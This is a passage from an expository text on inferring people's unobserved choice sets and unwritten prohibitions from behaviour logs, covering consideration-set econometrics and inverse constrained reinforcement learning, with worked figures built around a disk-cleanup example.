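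The difference between the two rates, 13.1 points per minute, measures the change in attention. Dividing it by the share of people who delete the backups, 32.9%, gives 0.40, so the proportion of people who compare routes is growing by 40% of its current value per minute. This matches the assumed rise of 20 points from a base of 50%. An analyst can observe all the shares and responses used in this calculation, but needs a further assumption to find the proportion itself. One option is to assume that everybody starts comparing routes once the habitual route is bad enough. Another is to assume that attention follows a logistic curve, in which case measurements at two lengths of the habitual route are enough.

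Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model, in which each option has its own chance of being noticed, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random subsets of ten university bookstore products at random prices, with expensive products more likely to appear. The researchers knew which products each screen had displayed but fitted the model without this information. A standard logit fitted as if all ten products were always available estimated a price coefficient of −0.054, less than a third of the −0.173 estimated from the products actually on screen. Expensive products were displayed more often, which made students seem less sensitive to price than they were. The consideration model estimated −0.196 or −0.157, depending on the estimation method. It also estimated the effect of price on whether a product appeared at 0.137 or 0.133, when the true value was 0.15.

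This is good evidence that choices alone can reveal which options people considered, though the conditions were favourable. The researchers generated the displays with the same kind of formula that the model assumes, so the test didn't cover cases where attention works differently. Estimates for rarely displayed products were also imprecise. One product had an estimated coefficient of 1.465 with a standard error of 0.539, compared with an estimate of 0.368 from the known displays.

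The method works only if the time taken by the option in question and by its rivals varies, and if that variation affects what people notice. If it doesn't affect what they notice, failing to consider an option creates no asymmetry in how choices respond to delays. In the example where 15% of people know about the backup folder, suppose that no change in the length of any route would lead the others to find it. Slowing either the programs or the backups then raises the other's share by 2.4 points per minute, so the responses are symmetric even though most people never considered the backups. The figures would be the same if the other 85% knew about the folder but a rule forbade them to touch it.

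### Accepting a range of answers

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) assumes much less about attention. Consideration sets can form in any way, including ways that depend on people's tastes, as long as each set contains at least a known minimum number of options. Because the assumptions are so weak, the method usually returns a range of values instead of a single estimate.

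If there are four routes and everyone weighs at least three, a person may have overlooked their favourite, but not both of their top two. They must therefore choose their first or second favourite. In general, with n options and a minimum of k, people choose from their best n − k + 1. For any group of options K, this gives the bound

share choosing from K ≤ share whose best n − k + 1 options include a member of K

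With a coefficient of −1 per minute, moving the videos ranks first or second for 4.0% of people. If 10% of people in the logs moved their videos, the coefficient can't be −1. The analyst checks each candidate value against the bounds for every group of options and keeps the values that pass.

When nobody deletes the backups, however, the data are consistent with any penalty for deleting them, because everyone in the logs might have overlooked that option. This includes values at which people would strongly prefer to delete their backups. Assuming that everyone considers all four routes would rule out such values, but only because the analyst added that assumption.

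Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to 111,890 American households choosing a car insurance deductible, the amount they pay towards a repair before the insurance covers the rest. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, and the researchers assumed that each household considered at least three of them. Their model can explain the choices only if at least 76% of the households did not consider all five.

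The popularity of the $200 deductible is part of the evidence. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 lowered the premium by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250. A household that finds the first increase worthwhile should also accept the second, which saves as much for half the additional risk. Almost no household should stop at $200, but 15.2% did, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Households could reasonably have chosen $200 if they never considered one of those two alternatives.

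Allowing for limited consideration also changed the estimates of how much people dislike risk. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the average household would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss. An earlier estimate by Cohen and Einav (2007), from Israeli car insurance, implied $267. Most of the new range is below that figure, so some apparent fear of risk may have been unawareness of the alternatives.

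The method needs only the choices and the attributes of the options, but it gives narrow ranges only if prices and risks vary enough between households. The 76% also depends on the assumption that households compare deductibles by expected utility, so a household that liked the number 200 would count as having a limited set. The result doesn't show why a set was limited. A sales agent may not have mentioned the $250 deductible, or a household may have ruled out $1,000 because it couldn't have paid that much after a crash.

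### Using past choices as the consideration set

Anything a person has chosen must have been in their consideration set. Crawford and colleagues use this to build *sufficient sets*, which contain only options the person is known to have had. One version consists of everything the person chose during the recorded period. In a logit, removing an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, so an analyst can estimate the coefficients from part of the true set. In their simulations where 30% of people lacked one of five options, assuming that everyone had all five gave an average error of 26.3% in the coefficient. Using each person's purchase history reduced the error to 0.6%. The method requires repeated choices by the same person, and a person who always picks the same option adds nothing to the estimate.

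Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, objected that not every subset of the true set can be used without correction. Popular options are more likely to appear in someone's history, just as short routes are more likely to come out of a route generator, so the formula needs a similar correction. The correction for each option depends on how often the person chose it divided by its probability. Over a long history, this ratio is nearly the same for every option, so the correction cancels out, provided the person's tastes, consideration set and options stay the same throughout.

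In his 2026 paper, Guevara proved that the method works under these conditions as the numbers of people and past choices both grow. He also simulated 1,000 people who each considered 10 of 100 options, and tested how accurately he could estimate the ratio of two coefficients using different choice sets. When he assumed that everyone considered all 100 options, the error was 32%.

| Past choices per person | Error when attributes stay fixed | Error when attributes change between choices |
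|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6% | −13% |
| 10 | 1.8% | −8.8% |
| 20 | 0.78% | −4.8% |
| 40 | 0.77% | −1.0% |

With changing attributes, the error became small only when people had chosen nearly everything they considered. After 40 choices, 75% of them had chosen all ten options. The method therefore works best when attributes are fixed, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cannot use such data because they need costs to change. Fixed attributes are hard to find on roads because travel times change from day to day. Even so, Guevara reports encouraging results by Arriagada and colleagues (2026), who pooled the choices of public transport passengers making the same journey in the same period. Their models predicted a fourth week of trips better than models with generated routes did.

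If the disk logs contain no deletions, the backups never enter anyone's sufficient set. The estimates for the other three routes can still be correct, regardless of why there were no deletions, but we learn nothing about the backups. But if the analysis pools people and one administrator deletes a backup folder, the backups enter the choice set of everyone in the group. The model will then treat colleagues who don't have the password as if they had considered deleting the folder and decided against it.

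## How do algorithms decide that an unused option is forbidden?

Constraint inference starts by predicting what people would do if nothing were forbidden. If only travel time mattered in the four-route network, people would take the 2-, 3-, 4- and 6-minute routes on 65.7%, 24.2%, 8.9% and 1.2% of trips, respectively. An algorithm then searches the logs for options that people were predicted to use but didn't. An option's absence is stronger evidence of a constraint when its predicted share is higher and when the logs cover more trips.

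### The arithmetic of absence

If people take a route with probability p on each trip, the chance that nobody takes it in N independent trips is (1 − p)^N. For the 6-minute route and 100 trips, this is about 0.30. In nearly a third of logs this size, nobody would move their videos, even if everyone was free to do so. For the 4-minute route, the chance is about 0.00009, so its absence needs an explanation other than chance.

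We can also calculate how much better a ban would fit the logs. When a ban removes a route with probability p, the other routes share all of the probability instead of 1 − p, so each becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. Every recorded trip used one of those other routes, so the logarithm of the likelihood, or *log-likelihood*, rises by

−N ln(1 − p)

The table gives the results when 100 trips miss one route and use all the others.

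| Missing route | Predicted probability | Chance that 100 trips miss it | Rise in log-likelihood from a ban | Trips needed before the chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes (move the videos) | 0.0120 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 248 |
| 4 minutes (caches, installers, logs) | 0.0889 | 0.00009 | 9.3 | 33 |
| 3 minutes (caches, programs) | 0.2418 | about 10^−12 | 27.7 | 11 |
| 2 minutes (delete the backups) | 0.6572 | about 3 × 10^−47 | 107.1 | 3 |

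A rise of 1.2 in log-likelihood means that the logs are 3.4 times as probable with a ban as without one. If we expected one route in a hundred to be off limits, the odds would then be about 30 to 1 against a ban. A rise of 9.3 makes the logs 11,000 times as probable, so the same starting odds become more than 100 to 1 in favour. But the formula compares a ban only with free choice among all four routes. A hidden folder or a missing password removes a route just as completely, so it raises the log-likelihood by the same amount.

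If an option never appears in n trips and we have no model to predict p, the rate at which people use it, the *rule of three* lets us be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. This limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing no uses in n trips is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 jobs without a deletion, people could still be deleting the backups 1% of the time. In the four-route network, a 5.2-minute penalty for deleting them would produce that rate without any rule. An agent that copied that rate would delete the backups about 100 times in 10,000 jobs. To show that people delete them less than once in 10,000 jobs, we would need logs of about 30,000 jobs without a deletion. The jobs must also be independent, because if one person with a fixed routine did all 300, we would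 learn only about that routine.

### Ranking bans by the trips they remove

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this arithmetic into the founding algorithm of the field. The analyst supplies the demonstrations, the reward people pursue, and a Markov decision process that leaves out the unknown rules. The algorithm assumes that people follow the maximum-entropy formula, which on a road map gives the logit probabilities. For a set of bans C, the probability of N demonstrations is then

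P(demonstrations given C) = Π exp(R(trip)) / Z(C)^N

Under a set of bans C, each allowed trip has probability exp(R(trip))/Z(C), where R(trip) is the trip's reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every trip that C allows. If C bans a step that appears in any demonstration, the probability of the demonstrations is zero. Otherwise C affects that probability only through Z(C), so the best bans remove the most probability from the prediction without banning a demonstrated step. In the four-route network, a ban on deleting the backups reduces Z from 0.206 to 0.071 and raises the probability of the 3-minute route from 0.24 to 0.71.

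A ban can apply to a state, to an action wherever it occurs, or to a feature the analyst has defined. "Destroys the only copy of a file" would be a useful feature for the disk job, but the algorithm can consider it only if the analyst recorded it. Some bans require further bans. If compressing old logs is forbidden, node 3 becomes a dead end, so the algorithm also bans the link leading to it.

Scobee and Sastry count anything infeasible or prohibited as a constraint. In one of their examples, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their algorithm would treat both limits the same way.

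If the algorithm can ban any combination of states and actions, the best fit always bans everything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Every unused option has some probability, so removing it raises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations at least slightly. This is also why the estimated penalty for deleting the backups grew without limit when nobody in the logs had deleted them. With one demonstration of the 3-minute route, the best fit would ban the other three routes and predict the 3-minute route with certainty. An agent that learned its rules this way would refuse to do anything new.

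Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to avoid this. The analyst could restrict the candidates to a library of plausible rules, or penalise large sets of bans, though the number of possible sets doubles with every extra state, action or feature. They chose the third, a greedy search, which adds one ban at a time, recalculating the probabilities after each and then picking the ban that removes the most remaining probability. A greedy search can miss the best combination, but they proved that its first two bans remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. Longer lists remove at least 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

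The search stops when the next ban would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure fit with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of trips match the observed ones. If a fraction p of the predicted trips use an option that no observed trip uses, banning it lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p), which is also the rise in log-likelihood per trip. They chose a threshold of 0.1, so a ban must remove more than 9.5% of the predicted trips.

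In the four-route network, if the 4-minute route is the only one missing, banning it improves the fit by 0.093 per trip. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm leaves the route open even if a million trips have missed it. A ban on deleting the backups improves the fit by 1.07 per trip, so a single 3-minute trip is enough to trigger it. That trip also leads to a second ban, because once the backups are off limits, the predicted share of the 4-minute route rises to 26%, and the algorithm bans that too. It then stops, because the 6-minute route has a share of only 4.7%. The threshold measures how much of people's behaviour a ban would explain, regardless of how many trips support the ban.

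### A grid and a room

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. Travellers went from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by moving to neighbouring cells, including diagonally, and preferred short trips. The hidden constraints covered some cells, some moves and a feature of certain cells. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, every constraint the algorithm inferred was correct, but it missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and left. Travellers heading right along the bottom would rarely want to make that move even if it were allowed.

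A further experiment varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten random draws for each combination. The share of inferred bans that were false fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the observed trips closely but many of the bans were false, so a good fit to a few demonstrations is no evidence that the bans are real.

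The researchers also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and estimated the walkers' reward from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It flagged only some of the obstacle's cells as forbidden, but those made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also flagged three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have flagged the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of flagging more cells by mistake.

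This test was unusually favourable because the researchers didn't have to guess the reward. They could infer it from recordings of how people walked when the room was empty. The equivalent for the disk job would be logs from before anyone had a reason to protect the backups.

For this algorithm to find a constraint, every demonstration must also obey it. If one person in 300 deletes the backups by mistake, the algorithm rules out a ban on deleting backups.

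### Reasoning from better alternatives

A year earlier, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used a stricter argument. If someone chose the fastest permitted way to do a job, every faster way must break a rule. By this logic, one person taking the 3-minute route proves that deleting the backups is forbidden. But one person taking the 6-minute route also proves that the 3- and 4-minute routes are forbidden, so the argument leads to a contradiction when the logs contain all three.

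Chou and colleagues therefore allow demonstrations to be worse than the best permitted option, by up to a known factor. Suppose people never take more than twice as long as they need to. If someone takes 6 minutes, the fastest permitted route must take at least 3, which rules out only deleting the backups. If someone takes 3 minutes, the fastest permitted route must take at least 1.5, which rules out nothing. The only evidence for a rule now comes from the people who moved their videos, and it fails if they wanted the videos on the other drive anyway.

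A robot has infinitely many possible movements, so the algorithm can't list all those that are more efficient than a demonstration. It samples them by *hit-and-run*: starting from one that is physically possible, it picks a random direction, goes a random distance that keeps the movement possible and more efficient than the demonstration, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and marks each as safe or unsafe. No demonstration may pass through an unsafe cell, and every more efficient movement must pass through at least one. The algorithm assumes each cell in turn is safe, and if no marking then satisfies both rules, that cell must be unsafe.

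There are about 34 million ways to mark the cells of a 5-by-5 grid as safe or unsafe. Chou and colleagues narrowed these down using four demonstrations around a U-shaped unsafe area. Using only the cells that the demonstrators visited left 256 possibilities, and adding the more efficient trips that nobody had taken left 3. With one demonstration, the counts were 262,144 and 11,648. Most of what the researchers learned about the unsafe area therefore came from working out what the demonstrators could have done instead.

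They also recorded people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. Since people don't steer perfectly, they treated any path with less than 90% of the recorded path's cost as certainly unsafe, and gave paths between 90% and 100% a probability of being unsafe that fell steadily to zero. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments, which they had expected because this rule can mislabel safe paths as unsafe.

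### Learning a constraint with a neural network

Grids become impractical for robots whose state consists of dozens of numbers. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Malik, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of bans with a neural network that scores every state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding low-scoring actions. Then the network raises the scores of what the experts did and lowers those of what the agent did.

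In an introductory example, an agent can cross either of two bridges, and there is a lion on the shorter one. The agent's simulator doesn't include the lion, so the agent takes the short bridge in the first round. The expert always takes the long one. Training raises the scores of options the expert uses and lowers the scores of options the agent uses, so the short bridge's score falls and the agent switches in a later round. When the agent and the expert behave alike, the two adjustments cancel and the scores settle. A neural network can also forbid every option that is missing from the expert's trips, so training includes a penalty that pulls all scores towards 1, the score for a permitted option.

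Malik and colleagues tested this on a small racetrack and two simulated robots. On the racetrack, an agent could earn more by stepping back and forth on one rewarded tile than by driving laps, and one 200-step demonstration was enough to stop this behavior. The robots earned reward for distance in either direction and could move backwards more easily, but the region more than three units behind the start was off limits. The agents reached expert-level reward with 10 demonstrations for one robot and 45 for the other. An imitation method adapted to use the known reward did equally well.

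The methods produced different results when Malik and colleagues applied the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to two others: a simple point-shaped robot with a different task, and a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert level with the new method's constraint. With the imitation method's constraint, they never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than robots with no constraint, whose runs ended as soon as they entered it. The imitation method had banned far too much. Counting violations would not have revealed this, because a robot that hardly moves also stays out of the forbidden region.

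Later tests with human demonstrations were less encouraging. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 keyboard demonstrations without constraint violations for each of four simulated tasks. They then trained agents with the method of Malik and colleagues and with VICRL, a variant that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. The table compares VICRL with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores constraints. The safety cost counts violations, so lower is better.

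| Task | Safety cost, PPO | Safety cost, VICRL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 57.2 | 63.0 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 408.7 | 5.5 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 431.8 | 34.7 | −14.1 | 14.1 |
| Push a box with a car | 238.6 | 55.8 | −9.1 | 7.5 |

VICRL clearly succeeded in the circle task. It had no useful effect in the goal task, and in the two car tasks it reduced violations but failed at the task itself. The original method was less safe than VICRL in the circle task and both car tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros were promoting their own method, but they tuned the older methods extensively on the goal task, and VICRL still failed there. Their method, which doesn't try to identify the constraints, cut the cost in the goal task to 34.2, but its reward was only 5.3.

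### Simulating what the experts could have done

Methods that alternate between training an agent and updating a constraint need either a simulator or an agent that can safely break rules while it learns. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this requirement with a method called Counterfactual KKT, which combines the older argument about better alternatives with a constraint represented by a neural network.

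The method uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how actions change the state. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, makes 64 randomly altered versions of each, and uses the model to predict where they lead. It keeps the versions whose predicted reward, including the estimated value of the final state, is higher than that of the expert's own actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the expert's behaviour is the best permitted and the predictions are exact, every version kept this way breaks a constraint at some step. The method therefore trains a network to give these versions high constraint values.

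KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions describe the best point that a constraint allows. Let r be the reward and c the constraint function, which is positive for forbidden steps. If we leave out the terms for how one state leads to the next, the conditions are

∇r = λ∇c, with c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0

The gradient ∇r points in the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and λ measures how strongly the constraint opposes that rise. If the expert stops at a point where the reward is still rising, λ must be positive. Then c must be zero, which means the expert is at the edge of what is allowed. For example, if a robot earns more for going faster but holds its speed at 0.5, there is probably a limit at 0.5. The method applies an approximate version of these conditions to single steps because training on whole demonstrations was numerically unstable.

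Zhang and colleagues compared Counterfactual KKT with three methods that learn from recorded data: ICSDICE, which infers constraints, and SMODICE and IQ-Learn, which imitate behaviour. All three also received recordings of behaviour that might break the constraints. In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas, as a share of the area covered by either. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden, so the result reflects the shape of the learned area, not how much each method would forbid by itself.

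Five tasks with simulated robots also tested that. Each task provided 50,000 steps of expert behaviour, and the competing methods received another 200,000 steps of other behaviour. The first two columns of figures give violations per 1,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two give the share of the other behaviour that was actually permitted and the share that Counterfactual KKT classified as permitted.

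| What was forbidden | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Truly permitted | Permitted by Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant: fast joint rotation | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper: large foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah: position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker: speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

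Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in every task, though in HalfCheetah the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. SMODICE had even fewer violations in the Walker task, 37.6, but earned much less reward. The learned constraints were too strict overall in all five tasks, and for the Hopper they permitted only about half as much as they should have. The claim that no unsafe data is needed applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained the robots' final behaviour on the mixed recordings for every method, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

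They also tested each half of the method separately. Trained only on the simulated alternatives, the network banned every step in the mixed recordings in all five tasks, because it had seen only examples of forbidden behaviour. Trained only with the KKT conditions, it permitted too much in four of the five tasks, including 99% of the steps in the first. The simulated alternatives were good evidence, since 92% to 100% of those that passed the test did break a constraint.

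### What the analyst has to supply

None of these methods starts from demonstrations alone.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the demonstrations must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | The reward, where every action leads, the candidate bans and a threshold | Free of violations, and close to the maximum-entropy formula |
| Chou and colleagues | The cost of each task, how the robot moves, its control limits, and start and goal | Free of violations, and within a known factor of the best permitted cost |
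| Malik and colleagues | The reward, a simulator to train in and the strength of the penalty on bans | Free of violations, and close to the maximum-entropy formula |
| Counterfactual KKT | The reward, including how it changes with small changes in behaviour, and the weights of the training terms | Free of violations, close to the best permitted, and varied enough to learn how actions change the state |

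All four also assume that the demonstrators obey the same rules, which is wrong if administrators may delete backups and other people may not.

For the disk job, the hardest requirement to meet is knowing the reward. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as given and infer only the constraints. Some methods estimate both, but errors in the reward can lead to more constraint violations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with one learned by a neural network, violations rose in all five robot tasks, to roughly two to six times their previous level.

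An incomplete reward can also lead an algorithm to infer a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose that no rule protects the backups, but the work of making new ones deters people as much as 10 extra minutes would, and nobody deletes the backups in 300 jobs. If the reward counts only the recorded minutes, a ban on deletion raises the log-likelihood of those jobs by 321, and Scobee and Sastry's algorithm infers the ban. If the reward also counts the work as 10 minutes, the ban raises the log-likelihood by only 0.026, and the algorithm doesn't infer it.

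## Which prohibitions stay hidden however many routes are observed?

With 300 jobs, a ban on deleting the backups is almost impossible to distinguish from a dislike that makes people spend up to 10 extra minutes to avoid it. With 35,000 jobs, we would expect about three deletions if people merely disliked deleting backups, and none if they were obeying a rule. More data would therefore solve this problem, but it doesn't help when two explanations predict exactly the same routes. Some prohibitions fail the test of *identification*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation.

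### A ban or a heavy cost

Suppose people hardly ever take the link from node 2 to node 3, which stands for deleting old installers. They may dislike it as much as five extra minutes of work because some installers are hard to find again, or a company rule may forbid it. If they only dislike it, the 4-minute route is equivalent to a 9-minute one, and its probability falls from 0.0889 to about 0.00066. There is then a 0.94 chance that nobody takes the route in 100 trips, so 100 trips provide almost no evidence either way. The other routes don't help, because their probabilities under the two explanations differ by less than 0.05 percentage points.

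A log of 10,000 trips would usually show whether the link is banned or only penalised. The penalty model predicts six or seven uses of the link, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.0014. A single use would rule out a ban that everyone obeys. Enough trips will reveal any given penalty, but heavier penalties take more trips, so every log is too short to reveal some of them. For a 95% chance of seeing the link used at least once, we need about 4,600 trips if the penalty is 5, 676,000 if it is 10, and 15 billion if it is 20.

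Now suppose the backup folder is locked, the other drive is full and no unused programs are left. This closes both direct links and the link from node 2 to node 4. The table gives the share of trips that use the link from node 2 to node 3.

| Links still open | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 50 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.066% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| All except the two direct links | 0.25% | Practically 0 | 0 |
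| Only those of the 4-minute route | 100% | 100% | No permitted route |

A logit model divides all the probability among the available routes, so when only one is left, it predicts that everyone takes it, however much they dislike it. If that route is banned, the trip cannot be made at all. An agent that had learned the prohibition as a penalty would delete the installers, while one that had learned it as a ban would stop and ask the user, even though both could have fitted the ordinary logs equally well. The difference matters because an agent is most likely to try something people avoid when its usual route is blocked. Tran and colleagues similarly warn that a reward that reproduces drivers' current behaviour may not correctly predict what they do when a road closes.

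The analyst could add giving up as an option. If giving up is as bad as 12 minutes of work, about 95% of people will go ahead with a route that is as bad as 9 minutes of work. Records from days when the usual routes were blocked are therefore far more informative than ordinary ones. If even one person deleted the installers on such a day, that would rule out a universally obeyed ban on deleting them. If everyone gave up, a ban would be more likely, though people might also just dislike deleting them more than they dislike 12 minutes of work. Logs that contain only completed jobs leave out everyone who gave up.

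### Rules that nobody has a reason to break

Reinstalling the operating system would also free some disk space. Suppose it takes 90 minutes and the company forbids it. If people were free to do it and cared only about time, the logit would predict it in fewer than one job in 10^38. The rule is *non-binding*, meaning people would behave the same way without it. Nobody could infer it from a real log, or even from an infinite one if people always took the best route.

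In the optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use, λ, the strength with which a constraint opposes the reward, is zero whenever the demonstrator stays strictly within the limit, so demonstrations can't reveal where that limit is. For example, if a robot works best at a speed of 0.3, its demonstrations will be the same whether the limit is 0.5 or 5.

A rule that never affected people's choices can start to matter when the time or effort an action takes changes. An agent that could reinstall the system in one minute would have a reason to break a rule against reinstalling, even if the people in its logs never did.

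One rule can also make another impossible to detect. Chou and colleagues proved that if a robot moves at most a distance Δx in each step, demonstrations can prove a region forbidden only to a depth of Δx from its edge. To prove that a point is forbidden, we need a trip people would have preferred to the one they took, on which every other point is safe. A trip deeper into the region has to cross the outer layer first, and that alone could explain why nobody took it. Similarly, if nobody may open the backup folder, we can't tell from the logs which files inside it people would be allowed to delete.

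What demonstrators minimise also limits what we can learn. If they minimise distance, a straight trip has no shorter alternative, so it reveals nothing about forbidden areas. This is why three possible maps remained after the four demonstrations in Chou and colleagues' 5-by-5 grid. The maps disagreed about two cells, and there was no start and goal for which going through only one of them would shorten the trip.

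Routes reveal even less when we assume less about the demonstrators. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) considers demonstrators whose routes can't be improved by small changes, though a very different route might be better. In one of its examples, an obstacle shaped like a line, with no area, is enough to explain every detour, so the demonstrations can't prove that any area is forbidden.

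Demonstrations of different tasks can help reveal prohibitions that stay hidden however often people repeat the same task. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses new start and goal points to reduce the uncertainty left by existing demonstrations. In the four-route network, starting people at node 2 would raise the probability that they take the disliked link from 0.00066 to 0.0025, so the number of trips needed would fall from about 4,600 to 1,200.

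### Many rewards fit the same routes

Even without any prohibitions, behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. The route probabilities stay the same if we multiply all the coefficients and the scale of the random terms by the same number, or add the same constant to every route's utility. Adding a constant to every link's cost leaves them unchanged only if all routes have the same number of links. In the four-route network, an extra cost of 1 per link would raise the cost of the 2-minute route to 3 and the 4-minute route to 7.

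A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. We give each node k an arbitrary number η(k) and change the utility of every link from k to m by

η(k) − η(m)

The numbers for the intermediate nodes cancel along a route, so every route from node 1 to node 4 changes by the same amount, η(1) − η(4). The table shows the effect of setting η(2) to 1 and the others to 0.

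| Step | Original cost | Cost after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the caches (1–2) | 1 | 2 |
| Uninstall programs (2–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Delete old installers (2–3) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Compress old logs (3–4) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two routes through node 2 still cost 3 and 4, and every link has the same probability as before, so no number of observed trips will show which column is correct. But suppose the caches grow so large that emptying them is enough to finish the job. With the original costs, about 73% of people would empty the caches and 27% would delete the backups. With the shaped costs, the two options would be equally popular, at almost 50% each.

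Economists have the same problem with choices made in sequence. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews a result by Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Choices reveal differences in the total value of the options, including what each makes possible later, but not how much of that value is immediate. Analysts often set the payoff of one option to zero in every state to get around this. That is harmless for a one-off choice, but in a sequence of choices it amounts to picking one of the shaped rewards, and a wrong pick can lead to wrong predictions.

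*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in maximum-entropy models where the starting points and the effects of actions are fixed, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to steps that never occur.

An agent still has to act on some reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares picking any reward that fits, preparing for the worst one, and averaging over them. It favours averaging and derives a formula for the average over a bounded part of the set of those rewards. Averaging is a reasonable compromise for ordinary penalties but risky for prohibitions. If some of the rewards make an action disastrous and others make it harmless, the average is a moderate penalty, which an agent with no good alternatives will accept.

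### When the reward and the rule are both unknown

If nobody deletes the backups, people might still love to delete them and be stopped only by a ban. This explanation seems far-fetched, but it fits the logs as well as a ban on people who care only about time, because under a ban we never see how attractive the forbidden action is.

Most methods take the reward as given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they then look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. According to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), learning both the reward and the constraints would require a way to specify which combinations to prefer. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) works with a set of feasible constraints instead of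 a single answer.

Even a known constraint makes the reward harder to identify. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, which we can think of as a slow and a quick way to do a job. The quick way has a utility of 2 and the slow way 0, so people would choose the quick way 88% of the time, but a rule limits them to 75% and they choose it exactly that often. An analyst who ignored the rule would estimate the difference in utility as ln 3, or about 1.10, while one who knew about it could conclude only that the difference is at least that large, since people who wanted the quick way even more would still stop at 75%.

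Their first main theorem describes every reward that fits an expert's behaviour. It covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and known limits on the expected total of one or more safety costs. It also requires Slater's condition, which roughly means that some behaviour satisfies the limits with room to spare. If μ records how often the expert takes each action in each state, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

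r = g + u + c + e

Here g is a gradient that depends on μ and on how the model represents randomness, and u is any potential shaping. The term c is any non-negative weighted sum of the safety costs whose limits the expert has reached. The term e lowers, by any amount, the reward of actions the expert never takes. In maximum-entropy models, e is zero because every possible action has nonzero probability. If the expert also stays below every limit, only shaping is left.

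The second main theorem gives a condition for using learned rewards elsewhere. It assumes that the expert's reward is among the candidates, that each reward has a single best behaviour, and that randomness works like entropy, which keeps every action possible. The learned rewards then produce the right behaviour after any small change in where actions lead, and under any level of the safety limits, if and only if each differs from the true reward by at most a constant. When the analyst considers every possible reward and there is more than one state, this condition always fails because of shaping.

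Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the reward can be identified exactly if it is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of those features can imitate shaping, a safety cost or a mixture of the two. Analysts can check this when they know where every action leads. In the four-route network, a reward that depends only on minutes meets this condition, because shaping changes every route's reward by the same amount and the routes have different lengths.

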